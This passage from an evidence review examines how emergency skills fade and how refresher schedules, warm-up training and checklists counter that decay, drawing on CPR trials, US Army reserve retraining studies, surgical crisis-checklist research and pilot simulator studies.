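- Memory strength: *M* = *N*^*c* × *T*^(−*d*)
- Decay rate: *d* = *b* + *m* × the average of 1 / ln(*lag* + *e*)
- Elapsed time: *T* = the weighted average age of the practice sessions, with each weight proportional to *t*^(−*x*)
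- Predicted score: *P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^((τ − *M*) / *s*))

*N* is the number of practice sessions, *lag* is the time between one session and the next, *t* is the time since a given session, and *e* is about 2.718. All times are in seconds. *M* rises with practice and falls with time. Longer lags reduce the decay rate, which is how the equation represents the spacing effect. Recent sessions count for more in *T* than old ones.

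The constants *c* and *x* are fixed at 0.1 and 0.6. The other four are *b* and *m*, which control the decay rate, and τ and *s*, which convert memory strength into a score. A computer estimates these four by trying values until the equation's predicted scores match the learner's past scores as closely as possible.

### Finding a refresher date

Suppose an operator rehearses an eight-step pump shutdown on 1, 8, 15 and 22 January. His supervisor records the share of steps he gets right each time, and wants him to practise again before his predicted score falls below 80%. Let the fitted constants be *b* = 0.05, *m* = 0.5, τ = 0.22 and *s* = 0.05 (all invented). She can check any date by working through the equation. For 2 April, 70 days after the last session:

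1. There were four sessions, so *N*^*c* = 4^0.1 = 1.149.
2. Each lag was seven days, or 604,800 seconds. Since 1 / ln(604,800 + *e*) = 0.0751, the decay rate is *d* = 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.0751 = 0.0876.
3. The sessions are now 70, 77, 84 and 91 days old, with weights of 27%, 26%, 24% and 23%. The weighted average is 80 days, so *T* is about 6.92 million seconds.
4. Memory strength is *M* = 1.149 × 6,920,000^(−0.0876) = 0.289.
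5. The predicted score is *P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^((0.22 − 0.289) / 0.05)), or 80%.

The unrounded score is just above 80% on 1 April and just below 80% on 2 April, so she should hold the refresher by 1 April.

The next table shows what would happen if the operator had the same four sessions, again ending on 22 January, but with different gaps between them.

| Gap between sessions | Score after 7 days | Score after 70 days | Score after 180 days | First day below 80% |
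|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 89% | 71% | 61% | Day 26 |
| 7 days | 91% | 80% | 72% | Day 70 |
| 30 days | 90% | 83% | 77% | Day 120 |

Weekly sessions are slightly better than monthly ones for a test after seven days, but monthly sessions are better after 70 days, because a longer gap slows the decay but also makes the earlier sessions older. The pattern resembles the one Cepeda and colleagues found in 2008, but it doesn't independently support their result, because the equation's developers designed it to reproduce the spacing effect.

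### How far to trust the date

The refresher date is much less certain than it looks. If *b* were 0.052 instead of 0.050, the predicted score seven days after the last weekly session would be 89% instead of 91%, but the refresher would move from day 70 to day 47. The supervisor could hardly notice a two-point difference, because each of the eight steps is worth 12.5 points. She is also estimating four constants from only four scores, so the equation could match those scores closely and still predict badly.

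A proper test would fit the equation to a learner's early scores and then compare its predictions with the learner's later scores. *Improving Predictive Accuracy of Models of Learning and Retention* notes that the predictions of many models of learning have not been validated. It tries to improve the equation's accuracy with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which uses other learners' scores to help estimate each person's constants. That should help most when someone has few scores of their own, as people who train for rare emergencies usually do.

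Brain-training scores are weak evidence about emergencies because people play the games often and under no threat. *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, by Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, reports a more relevant test, in which a related tool chose refresher dates for nursing students.

The equation also leaves out much of what affects a real response, including the care taken in rehearsal, stress, unfamiliar equipment and faults that the operator has never seen. Sense, Krusmark and Jastrzembski list the limited information it can use about a learner as one of its weaknesses.

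Even a perfect prediction would be of little use if the supervisor chose the wrong standard. As with the Army's pass rates, someone can score well on single steps and still have a poor chance of getting them all right. To have an 80% chance of completing the shutdown correctly, the operator would need about a 97% chance of getting each of the eight steps right. With the constants above, his predicted score would be below that even a week after his last session, so he would need more initial practice or a checklist.

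## Refresher schedules tested in resuscitation

Resuscitation is one of the few emergency skills for which researchers have directly compared refresher schedules, randomly assigning people to practise more or less often and testing them months later. Yeung, Djarv and colleagues reviewed this research for ILCOR, the international resuscitation committee, in *Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training* (2020). They found 17 studies, 13 of them randomised. All 17 tested practical skills on manikins.

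Usually people take a course lasting a few hours or days and return a year or two later. Some of the 17 studies split the course into sessions spread over weeks or months. Others kept the course and added short refreshers afterwards. These studies are the better guide to how often people need to practise after they qualify.

### What fades after a CPR course

Rescuers should press the chest 50–60 mm deep at 100–120 compressions a minute, with their hands in the right place. They should let the chest spring back fully after each compression (recoil) and give breaths of the right volume. People can be good at some of these skills and bad at others.

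Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, recruited 475 first-year nursing students in the United States with current basic life support certificates. On their first test, the students placed their hands correctly for about 96% of compressions and allowed full recoil for about 99%. But only about 70% of compressions were deep enough, and fewer than half were at the right rate. The students scored around 20 out of 100 for breaths, well below the pass mark of 75. Oermann and colleagues had no scores from the day the students qualified, so some students may never have learned to give breaths properly.

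Studies that tested people more than once also suggest that depth and breaths are the weak points. In a 2011 trial by Oermann, Kardong-Edgren and Odom-Maryon, summarised by Yeung and colleagues, students with no monthly practice pressed to an average depth of 39.6 mm at nine months and 36.5 mm at twelve months, when about 40 mm was considered acceptable. Their breaths averaged less than the recommended 500 ml all year. In a 2018 trial by Lin and others, staff who trained only once a year pressed deep enough on 58% of compressions after six months. They did better on rate (79%) and recoil (89%), and both figures were almost the same at twelve months.

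Knowledge of CPR also fades, though perhaps more slowly. Dal and Sarpkaya (2013), in *Knowledge and psychomotor skills of nursing students in North Cyprus*, gave 83 students a questionnaire marked out of 23. The average score was 9.3 before a lecture and practice session, 17.0 a month later and 14.9 after six months. Between the first month and the sixth, the students lost about a quarter of what they had gained. In *Traditional versus blended CPR training program*, knowledge had fallen slightly by six months and then stayed steady until twelve.

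Estimates of how fast overall skill fades vary widely. According to the American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), its current guidelines on resuscitation training, skills often show decay within three months. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students in which average retention was 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. These claims are compatible, because a loss can be detectable at three months and still be small. The levelling off after 30 months is less certain, because the study compared different students at each interval and some year groups may have been better.

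### A trial of four schedules

The most direct test of how often to practise is Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues' *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019). They randomly assigned nurses to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session, the nurses did two minutes of CPR on a manikin, with a coach and a display of their performance. They had up to three attempts to reach a standard called Excellent CPR, which required at least 90% of compressions to be right on each of depth, rate and recoil.

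The groups performed about equally well at the start. After a year, Anderson and colleagues tested the 167 nurses included in the analysis:

| Practice interval | Nurses tested | Reached Excellent CPR | 95% interval | Sessions before the test | Months since last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26 | 15 (58%) | 39–74% | 12 | 1 |
| 3 months | 46 | 12 (26%) | 16–40% | 4 | 3 |
| 6 months | 47 | 10 (21%) | 12–35% | 2 | 6 |
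| 12 months | 48 | 7 (15%) | 7–27% | 1 | 12 |

(The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts. The last two columns assume that everyone practised at the start and that the final test came before any more practice.)

The monthly group did significantly better than each of the others, but 42% of its members still missed the standard. The standard is strict. A nurse who pressed to the right depth on 89% of compressions would fail no matter how good the rest of her CPR was.

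Lin's trial gave a very similar result. After a year, 54% of the staff who practised monthly reached an excellent standard, compared with 15% of those who trained annually. This makes it less likely that Anderson and colleagues' result was a fluke, but the two trials are not fully independent because Lin and Adam Cheng worked on both.

### What the trial can show

By the final test, the monthly group had practised up to twelve times as often as the annual group, and its last session was one month earlier instead of twelve, so the groups differed in more than the gap between sessions. Each session allowed at most three two-minute attempts, which gave a nurse in the annual group up to six minutes of practice before the test, compared with up to 72 minutes for a nurse in the monthly group.

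The trial therefore can't show that practising at short intervals makes skill last longer. If both groups had stopped practising when the trial ended, the monthly group might have kept its lead for years or lost it within months. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same number of sessions, close together for one group and far apart for the other, and then test everyone the same length of time after their last session.

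This matters less to a hospital choosing a schedule, because monthly refreshers bring both more practice and more recent practice, so the trial compares the hospital's real options. But the trial probably exaggerates the difference in day-to-day readiness, because it tested every group at the end of its interval. Patients can collapse at any time, including the week after the annual session, when the annual group would presumably do much better than 15%.

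Dropout is a more serious problem. It was highest in the monthly group, where only 26 nurses took the final test, compared with 46 to 48 in the other groups. If the monthly group had started with 48 nurses and none of the 22 who left could have reached the standard, only 15 of 48, or 31%, would have succeeded, barely more than the 26% in the three-month group. That assumption is pessimistic, since some nurses probably left because they were busy rather than bad at CPR. Still, the trial is much better evidence about nurses who keep attending than about a whole workforce.

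### Three months or six

In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Brazilian medical students to practise every three months or every six months. At six months they compared 23 students in the first group with 20 in the second. The median overall score was 98% in both groups, and the median share of compressions at the right depth was 77.0% in the first group and 77.5% in the second. They concluded that practice every six months may be enough.

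This finding is consistent with that of Anderson and colleagues, who also found little difference between practice every three months and every six (26% and 21%). The large improvement in their study came with monthly practice, which Silva and colleagues didn't test.

Neither trial shows that the two intervals are equally good. Anderson and colleagues' figures are compatible with anything from the three-month schedule being 12 percentage points worse to its being 22 points better. Silva and colleagues recruited only enough students to detect a large difference, and their method would have hidden a smaller one. They counted each student's best score out of three attempts, so a poor first attempt after a long break didn't lower the result. Their simulator also gave feedback. In the first session, the median score was 60% without feedback and 95% with it, so scores with feedback left little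 room for one group to do better than the other.

The students also got CPR practice outside the trial. In the six months before it, they had typically done CPR two or three times on real patients and three times in simulations, and their course continued to include both. After six months they did better than in their first session with feedback, which would be surprising if they had not practised in between. The result may hold for people who do CPR regularly, but it is weak evidence about people who almost never do.

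A trial of nurses by Sullivan and others did find a difference between three months and six. Yeung and colleagues report how long the nurses took to act in a simulated cardiac arrest after standard training alone, or with 15-minute refreshers at work:

| Refreshers | Median time to first compression | Median time to defibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Every 6 months | 21 seconds | 138 seconds |
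| Every 3 months | 14 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Every 2 months | 13 seconds | 109 seconds |

Shortening the interval between practice sessions from six months to three cut the time to the first compression by seven seconds, and shortening it from three to two cut only one more. In Anderson and colleagues' trial, by contrast, most of the benefit appeared only with monthly practice. The results may differ because the measures did. Nurses probably need less practice to remember to start promptly than to press accurately for two minutes. If so, the best interval depends on which of these matters more in the emergency.

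Even one refresher can help people who have had little training. In a trial by Nishiyama and others, members of the public took a 45-minute course, and some had a 15-minute refresher six months later. At twelve months, those who had the refresher gave an average of 69 good compressions in a two-minute test, compared with 36 for the rest. The refresher group was no better at using a defibrillator and didn't start compressions significantly sooner.

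### The same number of sessions at different gaps

Oermann and colleagues gave every student four sessions, which avoided one of the problems in Anderson's design. They randomly assigned the students to gaps of a day, a week, a month or three months between sessions, and 396 of the 475 finished. Each session began with a test without feedback, so the scores reflect skill before relearning.

| Gap between sessions | Compressions: first test | Compressions: fourth test | Breaths: first test | Breaths: fourth test |
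|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| 7 days | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| 30 days | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| 90 days | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

Students with shorter gaps between sessions improved more, but they were also tested sooner after their last session. The daily group took its fourth test one day after practising and the three-month group about 90 days after, so the daily group may have scored higher only because its members had less time to forget. Oermann and colleagues say the study did not focus on retention, and suggest that beginners might learn quickly through closely spaced sessions and then spread out their practice to maintain the skill.

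The three-month group did well on compressions, given how much longer it had to forget. Its average score was only nine points below the daily group's and rose at every test, so students learned more in each session than they lost over the next three months. The longer gap lowered scores for breaths much more. After three practice sessions over nine months, the group's average for breaths was still below the pass mark of 75.

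### Schedules fitted to the person

In their study of personalised schedules, Oermann and colleagues also examined retention. Nursing students first had four sessions at short gaps (1 or 7 days) or long ones (30 or 90 days). For the next year, they had refreshers every three months, every six months, or on dates chosen for each student by a tool related to the Predictive Performance Equation. Silva and colleagues write that the study suggests starting with gaps of 1–7 days and lengthening them to 30–90 days could speed up learning and reduce the differences between students.

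A tool that personalises refresher dates will probably raise weak students' scores if it calls them back more often, but so would any schedule that gave them more practice. To show that the tool's predictions are useful, researchers would need to compare it with fixed dates while keeping the number of refreshers equal, or show that it achieves the same scores with fewer refreshers.

Personalised refresher dates would help most where people differ widely, as the nursing students did. Their first compression scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

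### What the guidelines recommend

ILCOR reviews the evidence, and regional bodies such as the American Heart Association and the European Resuscitation Council write guidelines that draw on its reviews. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025* (Nabecker, de Raad and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European advice.

| Body | Recommendation | Strength and certainty |
|---|---|---|
| ILCOR | Courses may use spaced sessions instead of a single block | Weak recommendation, very low certainty |
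| American Heart Association | Add refreshers to courses taught in a single block | Class 1 (strong), level B-R (moderate-quality randomised evidence) |
| American Heart Association | It is reasonable to use spaced sessions instead of a single block | Class 2a (moderate), level B-R |
| European Resuscitation Council | Use spaced learning; repeating training at least once a year seems reasonable | No rating given |

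None of them identifies a best interval. Nabecker and colleagues say the best timing and frequency remain uncertain, and that organisations should adapt the schedule to their own needs and those of their learners.

ILCOR and the American Heart Association rate largely the same trials very differently. Yeung and colleagues rated the evidence very low, mainly because of serious risk of bias, and the studies were too different to pool. The American Heart Association says the usual grading system is hard to apply to studies of education, and its experts also considered how important an idea is in the science of education and whether results on manikins were likely to carry over to patients. Its higher rating is therefore not a sign that better evidence has appeared. ILCOR's "very low" seems fairer as a description of what is known about patients, but the evidence that refreshers improve performance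 on a manikin is stronger than that, because several randomised trials agree.

There is less evidence for splitting up the course itself. In one trial, Patocka and others gave ambulance staff a course in resuscitating children, either in four weekly sessions or over two consecutive days. Three months later, the weekly group was better at giving an infant breaths with a bag and mask and at putting a needle into the bone to deliver drugs, but no better at chest compressions. The American Heart Association's statement that knowledge decayed only in the two-day group is true but a little misleading, because both groups finished with almost the same score. The two-day group fell from 31.1 to 29.6 out of 33, and the weekly group from 30.3 to 29.7.

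ILCOR left spaced learning out of its most recent five-yearly review, Greif, Cheng and colleagues' *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* (2025), and covered it separately in *Education Implementation and Teams* (2026). For the 2026 update, reviewers searched for studies published between January 2022 and February 2025 and found two. Ranjbar, Sharif-Nia and colleagues' *The effect of spaced E-Learning on knowledge of basic life support* (2024) compared three one-hour online sessions with one three-hour session. Students in the spaced group knew more up to a month later, but their practical skills weren't tested. In the other study, by Soares and others, the spaced group had better skills after three months, but only 31 of 53 students finished, and timetables determined who was in each group.

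ILCOR kept its recommendation unchanged and advised against another full review. That is sensible for the question it asked, which was whether to spread training out at all. But neither new study compared refresher intervals, so the update doesn't show whether people should practise every one, three or six months.

### Effects on patients

Yeung and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2019 and found none that measured CPR quality in real resuscitations or survival with good brain function. The nearest evidence is an observational study of newborns by Mduma and others, in which birth attendants practised resuscitation at work for three to five minutes a week. Deaths within 24 hours of birth fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000 (p = 0.040). Judging by other figures in Yeung and colleagues' review, there were about 4,900 births before the weekly practice began and 4,800 after, so deaths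 fell from roughly 55 to 35.

Staff also stimulated 16.3% of babies to breathe, up from 14.5%, and cleared the airways of 15.8%, up from 13.0%. They had rehearsed both steps, which makes it more believable that the practice saved lives. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so better staffing or a healthier group of mothers could also have lowered the death rate. The American Heart Association writes that the weekly sessions "reduced infant mortality", which is more than a before-and-after comparison can establish.

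The study also covers a fairly common emergency. At least one baby in eight needed some help, so staff soon had a chance to use what they had practised. The benefit could be smaller for people who practise for an event they may never see, because they don't get this reinforcement.

### Cost and attendance

Short sessions are cheap partly because a manikin that gives feedback can replace an instructor. In the United States, the Resuscitation Quality Improvement programme requires staff to show every three months that they can still do compressions and breaths, according to *Fuzzy Performance Profiles*. They practise at a mobile station, so nobody has to book a classroom.

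Silva and colleagues estimated the cost of training 500 students a year at their institution. Conventional training cost $27 per student. Training with a feedback manikin cost $26 in the first year and $18 afterwards, once the institution owned the manikin. They describe this as a saving of 47%, but the saving calculated from their totals ($13,878 and $8,871) is 36%. The estimate also leaves out the students' time, which could be the largest training cost for a hospital, because somebody has to cover for staff while they practise.

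Suppose a hospital has 500 staff and each session takes ten minutes, including the walk to the manikin. Monthly practice would take 1,000 hours a year, and practice every three months would take 333. If Anderson and colleagues' percentages held for everyone, monthly practice would bring about 160 more people up to the Excellent standard, using roughly four extra hours of staff time for each of them.

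That is a small commitment, but it depends on people attending. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, links frequent sessions to high dropout rates and higher costs. It also covers studies in which sessions as short as two minutes a month had the potential to improve performance on a manikin. A hospital that wants monthly practice would therefore do well to keep sessions very short, hold them on the ward during paid hours, and record who misses them. If many staff miss them, practice every three months could leave more staff ready, provided nearly everyone attends.

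## Warm-up training and checklists

In Anderson and colleagues' trial, 42% of the nurses who had monthly refreshers still missed the standard, and many organisations can't practise that often. They can instead plan for skills to fade. Warm-up training restores a skill shortly before people need it, and a cognitive aid, such as a checklist, reduces how much they have to remember.

### Retraining recalled soldiers

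The US Army relies on warm-up training when it recalls members of its Individual Ready Reserve. These people have returned to civilian life and most do no military training, but the Army can call them back in a war or national emergency. New rules for the reserve leave its day-to-day policies largely as they were a decade ago, according to the military news site Task & Purpose (2026).

In *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994) used a 1993 mobilisation exercise in Missouri to study how quickly such soldiers could get back to standard. Their 126 volunteers, 99 combat engineers and 27 carpenters and masons, had been off active duty for anything from seven months to more than ten years. The main analysis covered 76 of the engineers, after excluding 23 who had missed too much of the training or had incomplete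 records. It left out the carpenters and masons because their group was small and its instructors had concentrated on training rather than testing.

Half of the 76 had served at least one full tour of duty. The other half had joined through the National Guard or Army Reserve and spent only three to nine months on active duty, mostly learning the job.

The course ran from 4.30 in the morning until 10 at night for five days. After two days of fitness tests, shooting and general soldiering, the engineers spent three days on 18 tasks from their old job, such as assembling a bridge, priming explosives, and laying and removing mines. Before teaching each task, instructors invited anyone who thought he could already do it to take the test straight away. Very few volunteered, and most of those failed. These early tests are the study's best evidence of how the soldiers would have done without notice.

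Wisher and colleagues gave them a written test of job knowledge before and after the course. On the combat engineering tasks that the course covered, the average score rose from 62% to 74%, and the share of soldiers who reached 70%, which the researchers counted as proficient, rose from 38% to 63%. On the general soldiering tasks it covered, the average rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. On topics it didn't cover, the average stayed at 48%, so the soldiers had not improved just by taking a test twice.

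The next table divides the soldiers by service and by whether they scored in the top half on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test. It omits six soldiers who had no aptitude score.

| Service | Aptitude | Soldiers | Proficient before | Proficient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | Lower half | 22 | 9% | 36% |
| Initial training only | Upper half | 12 | 25% | 83% |
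| Full tour | Lower half | 18 | 44% | 50% |
| Full tour | Upper half | 18 | 78% | 100% |

Before the course, 61% of the soldiers with a full tour were proficient, compared with 15% of those without. After it, the figures were 75% and 53%. The course narrowed the gap, so the experienced soldiers' higher proficiency afterward is not evidence that they relearned faster.

Aptitude was more strongly related to relearning. Wisher and colleagues report that 57% of the upper half and 25% of the lower half were proficient before the course, and 93% and 47% afterwards, so the gap widened. (The counts in their table give 17 out of 40, or 43%, for the lower half after the course.) Among soldiers in the lower half who had served a full tour, only one more was proficient after five days than before. A commander who planned on five days for everyone would therefore have had many soldiers who were still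 not ready.

The soldiers did better on practical tests. Those with a full tour completed 85% of them without a mistake or a prompt, and the others completed 81%. But both groups took each test right after watching an instructor demonstrate the task. Wisher and colleagues warn that a soldier who passes with a lot of prompting may be copying the instructor and unable to do the task later. Nobody tested the soldiers again after a week or a month.

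### Whether time away mattered

At the time, the Army recalled the people who had left most recently first, starting with those who had been out for a year or less. Wisher and colleagues compared soldiers who had been off active duty for up to two years, two to four years, and more than four years. They found that time away had no systematic effect on knowledge before the course, improvement during it, or performance on the practical tests. They recommended that the Army consider prior service first, then aptitude, and time away last.

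Their data are too limited to show that time away is unimportant. To compare the three periods, they divided 31 soldiers with only initial training into six groups by aptitude and time away, about five per group. Among soldiers with a full tour, the difference in knowledge between the three periods narrowly missed statistical significance (p is about 0.06, calculated from their published figures). A regression in their appendix also lists months away as a significant predictor of knowledge after the course.

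Time since active duty is also a poor measure of time without practice for the National Guard and Army Reserve soldiers. Wisher and colleagues had no record of how long these soldiers had served in their units after initial training. A soldier who qualified six years earlier might have practiced laying mines with his unit until the previous summer. The results support adding service and aptitude to the Army's rule, but they don't support removing time since active duty.

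### Fast forgetting and fast relearning

Results from the call-up for Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 Gulf War, seem to differ. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) summarises an earlier study by Wisher, Sabol and others, who had records for more than 17,000 recalled soldiers and test scores for 6,390. Soldiers lost job knowledge mostly within six months of leaving, and weapons skill mostly after ten months.

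The two studies looked at different stages of forgetting. The Desert Storm study covered the first year, because the Army recalled only soldiers who had left within the past 12 months. Everyone in the 1993 exercise had been off active duty for at least seven months. If most job knowledge goes in the first six months, someone who has been away for one year will know little more than someone who has been away for five, and time away will hardly predict their scores. A forgetting curve that falls steeply and then flattens would fit this pattern better than a straight line. But both studies compared different people at different intervals, so neither can establish the shape of the curve.

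People who forget a skill quickly can also relearn it quickly. After eight weeks, the reservists who had trained on the M60 machine gun made several errors on their first attempt, but they needed only about two attempts, on average, to get back to a perfect run.

One likely reason is that relearning relies partly on recognition. A soldier who can't recall what to do after fitting a fuse may recognise the next step when shown it. Wisher and colleagues suggest that soldiers also retain general knowledge of the job, which helps them relearn a skill. A new recruit would have to learn both the steps and the general knowledge from scratch.

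Evans also observed a company of 241 recalled infantrymen during a ten-day refresher course and saw little apparent decay in their basic skills. For example, 89% of those who took a short-range test with a light machine gun met the standard. But the test was too easy to reveal much decay. The soldiers took it on the fifth day of the course, and those who had never qualified with the weapon did just as well as those who had.

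### Practice just before a medical procedure

Doctors have tried much shorter warm-ups, called just-in-time training. In a trial at Boston Children's Hospital, Flynn and colleagues randomly assigned 153 trainees to prepare in one of two ways before putting a breathing tube into an infant. One group practised on a mannequin with an expert coach within an hour before the procedure, and the other got the usual instruction in the operating room. *Neonatal endotracheal intubation*, an article on teaching the procedure, describes this trial. It also cites a systematic review, covering adults, children and newborns, which concluded that just-in-time training improves learning and performance. According to the article, the practice must be hands-on, and watching a video doesn't count.

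This design has a big advantage over the Army's exercise because it includes a control group and the trainees go on to treat real patients, but it is less informative about skill decay. Delle Donne and McGlynn (2026), in *Clinical Application of Just-in-Time Training to Support Resident Learning and Success*, write that nearly half of paediatric trainees don't reach the desired competence in this procedure by the end of their training. For many of them, a session on the mannequin is well-timed ordinary teaching of a skill they haven't yet mastered. It may help them more or less than it would help an experienced doctor who used to be good at the procedure but hasn't done it for a year.

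A trainee who practises with an expert gets both a warm-up and individual coaching, so either could explain a better result. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a third group that practises alone for the same length of time.

People usually remember less in the long run if they cram their practice into one session, but that matters little for a warm-up because the skill only has to last until the procedure, an hour or a day later.

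### Checklists for surgical crises

In 1924, the Philadelphia surgeon William Wayne Babcock proposed posting the steps for treating cardiac arrest on the operating-room wall and drilling staff in them regularly. The idea didn't spread widely in medicine for another 60 years.

In 2013, Arriaga and colleagues published the best-known test of checklists for emergencies during surgery. They had helped to write the checklists, which covered cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and malignant hyperthermia (a dangerous reaction to some anaesthetics), among other emergencies. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial and what happened when hospitals adopted the checklists.

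Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals in the Boston area spent a day in a simulator. Each team managed a randomly assigned half of its emergencies with checklists available and the other half from memory. Three doctors watched the recordings and marked whether the team had carried out each of 47 key steps. Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% with the checklists. After adjustment for the hospital, the type of emergency, and learning or tiredness during the day, the risk of missing a step was 0.28 times as high with a checklist (95% interval 0.18 to 0.42). All 17 teams did better with the checklists.

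The benefit is even larger when a team must complete every step. Suppose an emergency has six key steps and the team misses each one independently of the others. A team working from memory would complete all six 21% of the time (0.77⁶), and a team with a checklist would do so 69% of the time (0.94⁶).

Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a study in an emergency department, cites one on a surgical ward in which staff missed 10% of critical steps with an aid and 33% without one. In another, staff in a simulated intensive care unit completed nine key items with a checklist and seven without.

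The trial still leaves some doubt about how large the benefit would be in practice. The doctors who scored the recordings could probably see whether a team was holding a checklist, although an outside doctor who didn't know the purpose of the trial checked a random 15% of the data. The teams also knew that an emergency was coming, and the checklists were beside the anaesthesia machine and at the nurses' work area. In a real emergency, a team may not have thought about the checklists for months.

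### Checklists with real patients

Evidence from real emergencies, largely case reports and surveys, is much weaker because emergencies are rare and nobody can schedule them. *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events* mentions a four-month-old with malignant hyperthermia whom doctors saved with the help of an emergency manual, a book of such checklists. Doctors also used one when a 44-year-old's airways tightened during liver surgery. These cases show that people can use a manual under pressure, but not that the patients would have done worse without it. Doctors are also less likely to write up a case in which the manual didn't help.

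According to *Best Location and Reader Role in Usage of Emergency Manuals*, most staff who have used the manuals say that the manual helped their team deliver better care. Huang, Hoang and colleagues (2019) surveyed hospitals after anaesthesia departments across China had received free copies of a translated Stanford University manual. They concluded, in *Free Emergency Manual Books Improve Actual Clinical Use During Crisis in China*, that the free books increased use of the manual in real crises. Neither finding measures whether more patients survived.

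There is strong evidence that the World Health Organization's surgical checklist reduces deaths and complications, but teams use it in routine operations, so they practice with it constantly and don't have to remember that it exists. A crisis checklist may go unused for a year, and people can lose the habit of using it just as they lose other skills.

### How checklists fail

The simplest failure is that nobody opens the checklist. Even in the simulator, some people in Arriaga and colleagues' trial began with the checklist but put it down mid-crisis. They asked who should read it aloud, who was allowed to call for it, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance*, also note that people often don't use available aids consistently.

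A hospital can settle most of these questions in advance. It could tell staff to open the book whenever anyone calls for help, and name the person who will read it aloud so that the others can keep treating the patient. Staff also need to rehearse this, and simulated crises are a good time to do it. The three organisations that worked with Gawande and colleagues to introduce the checklists all used simulations to train their staff. Of the 362 people they trained, 91% found the checklists easy to use, though they formed that opinion in training.

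A checklist can also be out of date. Each of those organisations changed the checklists to match its own protocols and emergency phone numbers, which makes them more useful, but somebody has to replace every copy when those details change. All three chose to keep two copies in each operating room, so a hospital with 20 operating rooms would have 40 to replace. If it misses one, the team in that room may ring a number that nobody answers. It would help to put one person in charge of the copies, print a review date on the cover, and use the real copies in drills instead of a clean set from the training office.

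A wrong diagnosis is harder to guard against, because a team can follow the wrong checklist perfectly. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses during an operation. The team assumes she is bleeding and starts working through the page for severe bleeding, but she is having a severe allergic reaction and urgently needs adrenaline. The checklist may delay the correct treatment, because a team ticking off steps feels it is making progress. The set in Arriaga and colleagues' trial included checklists for unexplained low blood pressure and unexplained low oxygen, which let a team start from what it can see. It also helps to end each page with a question about what else could be wrong if the patient isn't improving.

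Some steps are too urgent to delay while someone reads a checklist. In Sullivan's trial, nurses who had no refreshers took a median of 33 seconds to begin chest compressions. If they had first spent 20 seconds finding the right page, the median would have been 53 seconds.

Staff therefore need to memorize the first one or two steps and refresh them regularly. One person can then start compressions while a colleague opens the manual. The manual is most useful for drug doses, less common causes and anything else people rarely remember under stress. It also has to be good, since the Army's method for predicting forgetting assumes that a mediocre aid hardly helps.

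### How much warning there is

Warm-up training suits events with a known date, and it takes little staff time. Suppose a plant has 20 operators and restarts a large pump once a year on a scheduled date. If the two operators on duty rehearse for two hours the day before, that takes four hours of staff time. Ten minutes of practice a month for all 20 would take 40 hours a year.

The notice must be long enough for the people who relearn slowly. *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options* (Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues, 1986), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommended that the military plan its reserve training around the time and resources it would have. The plant should therefore time how long its rustiest operators take to get back to standard. If some need three days and the plant gives them one, it should start training earlier or choose other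 operators.

If the pump fails without warning, the operators can't warm up, so they have to do the first steps from memory and then use the checklist for the rest. Being ready for that takes the 40 hours a year, although the plant could reduce them by having operators practise only the first steps and the use of the checklist.

Many emergencies come with a little warning. An ambulance crew may tell a hospital that a patient in cardiac arrest is ten minutes away. The hospital team does not have time for a full rehearsal, but it can open the manual, decide who will read it and who will do compressions, and talk through the first two minutes of treatment.

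A planned event can also make a particular emergency more likely. The pump may be most likely to fail during the restart, so the operators should spend part of their two hours practising the emergency shutdown.

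## Why people who pass drills can fail the real event

Suppose the plant drills its emergency shutdown every spring. After lunch, the supervisor tells the operators that a pump bearing is overheating and times them through the eight steps. They get faster every year, but they have never practised noticing the overheating or deciding that it is serious enough to stop the pump. If the real fault begins with an odd noise at three in the morning, their drill times are a poor guide to what they will do.

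This can also happen to people who train much more. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* describes the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in New York State. The aircraft stalled unexpectedly, and the crew pulled back on the controls, overriding an automatic safety system. Pilots learn early in training to lower the nose instead.

### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

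Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that airlines routinely rehearse: a stall, wind shear close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they did in training, but that they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they hadn't practised. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that they also took longer to respond in the unpractised versions.

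The pilots had just shown that they remembered what to do, so forgetting can't explain the difference. They needed practice at recognising the emergency, and repeating the usual drill more often would not have helped much.

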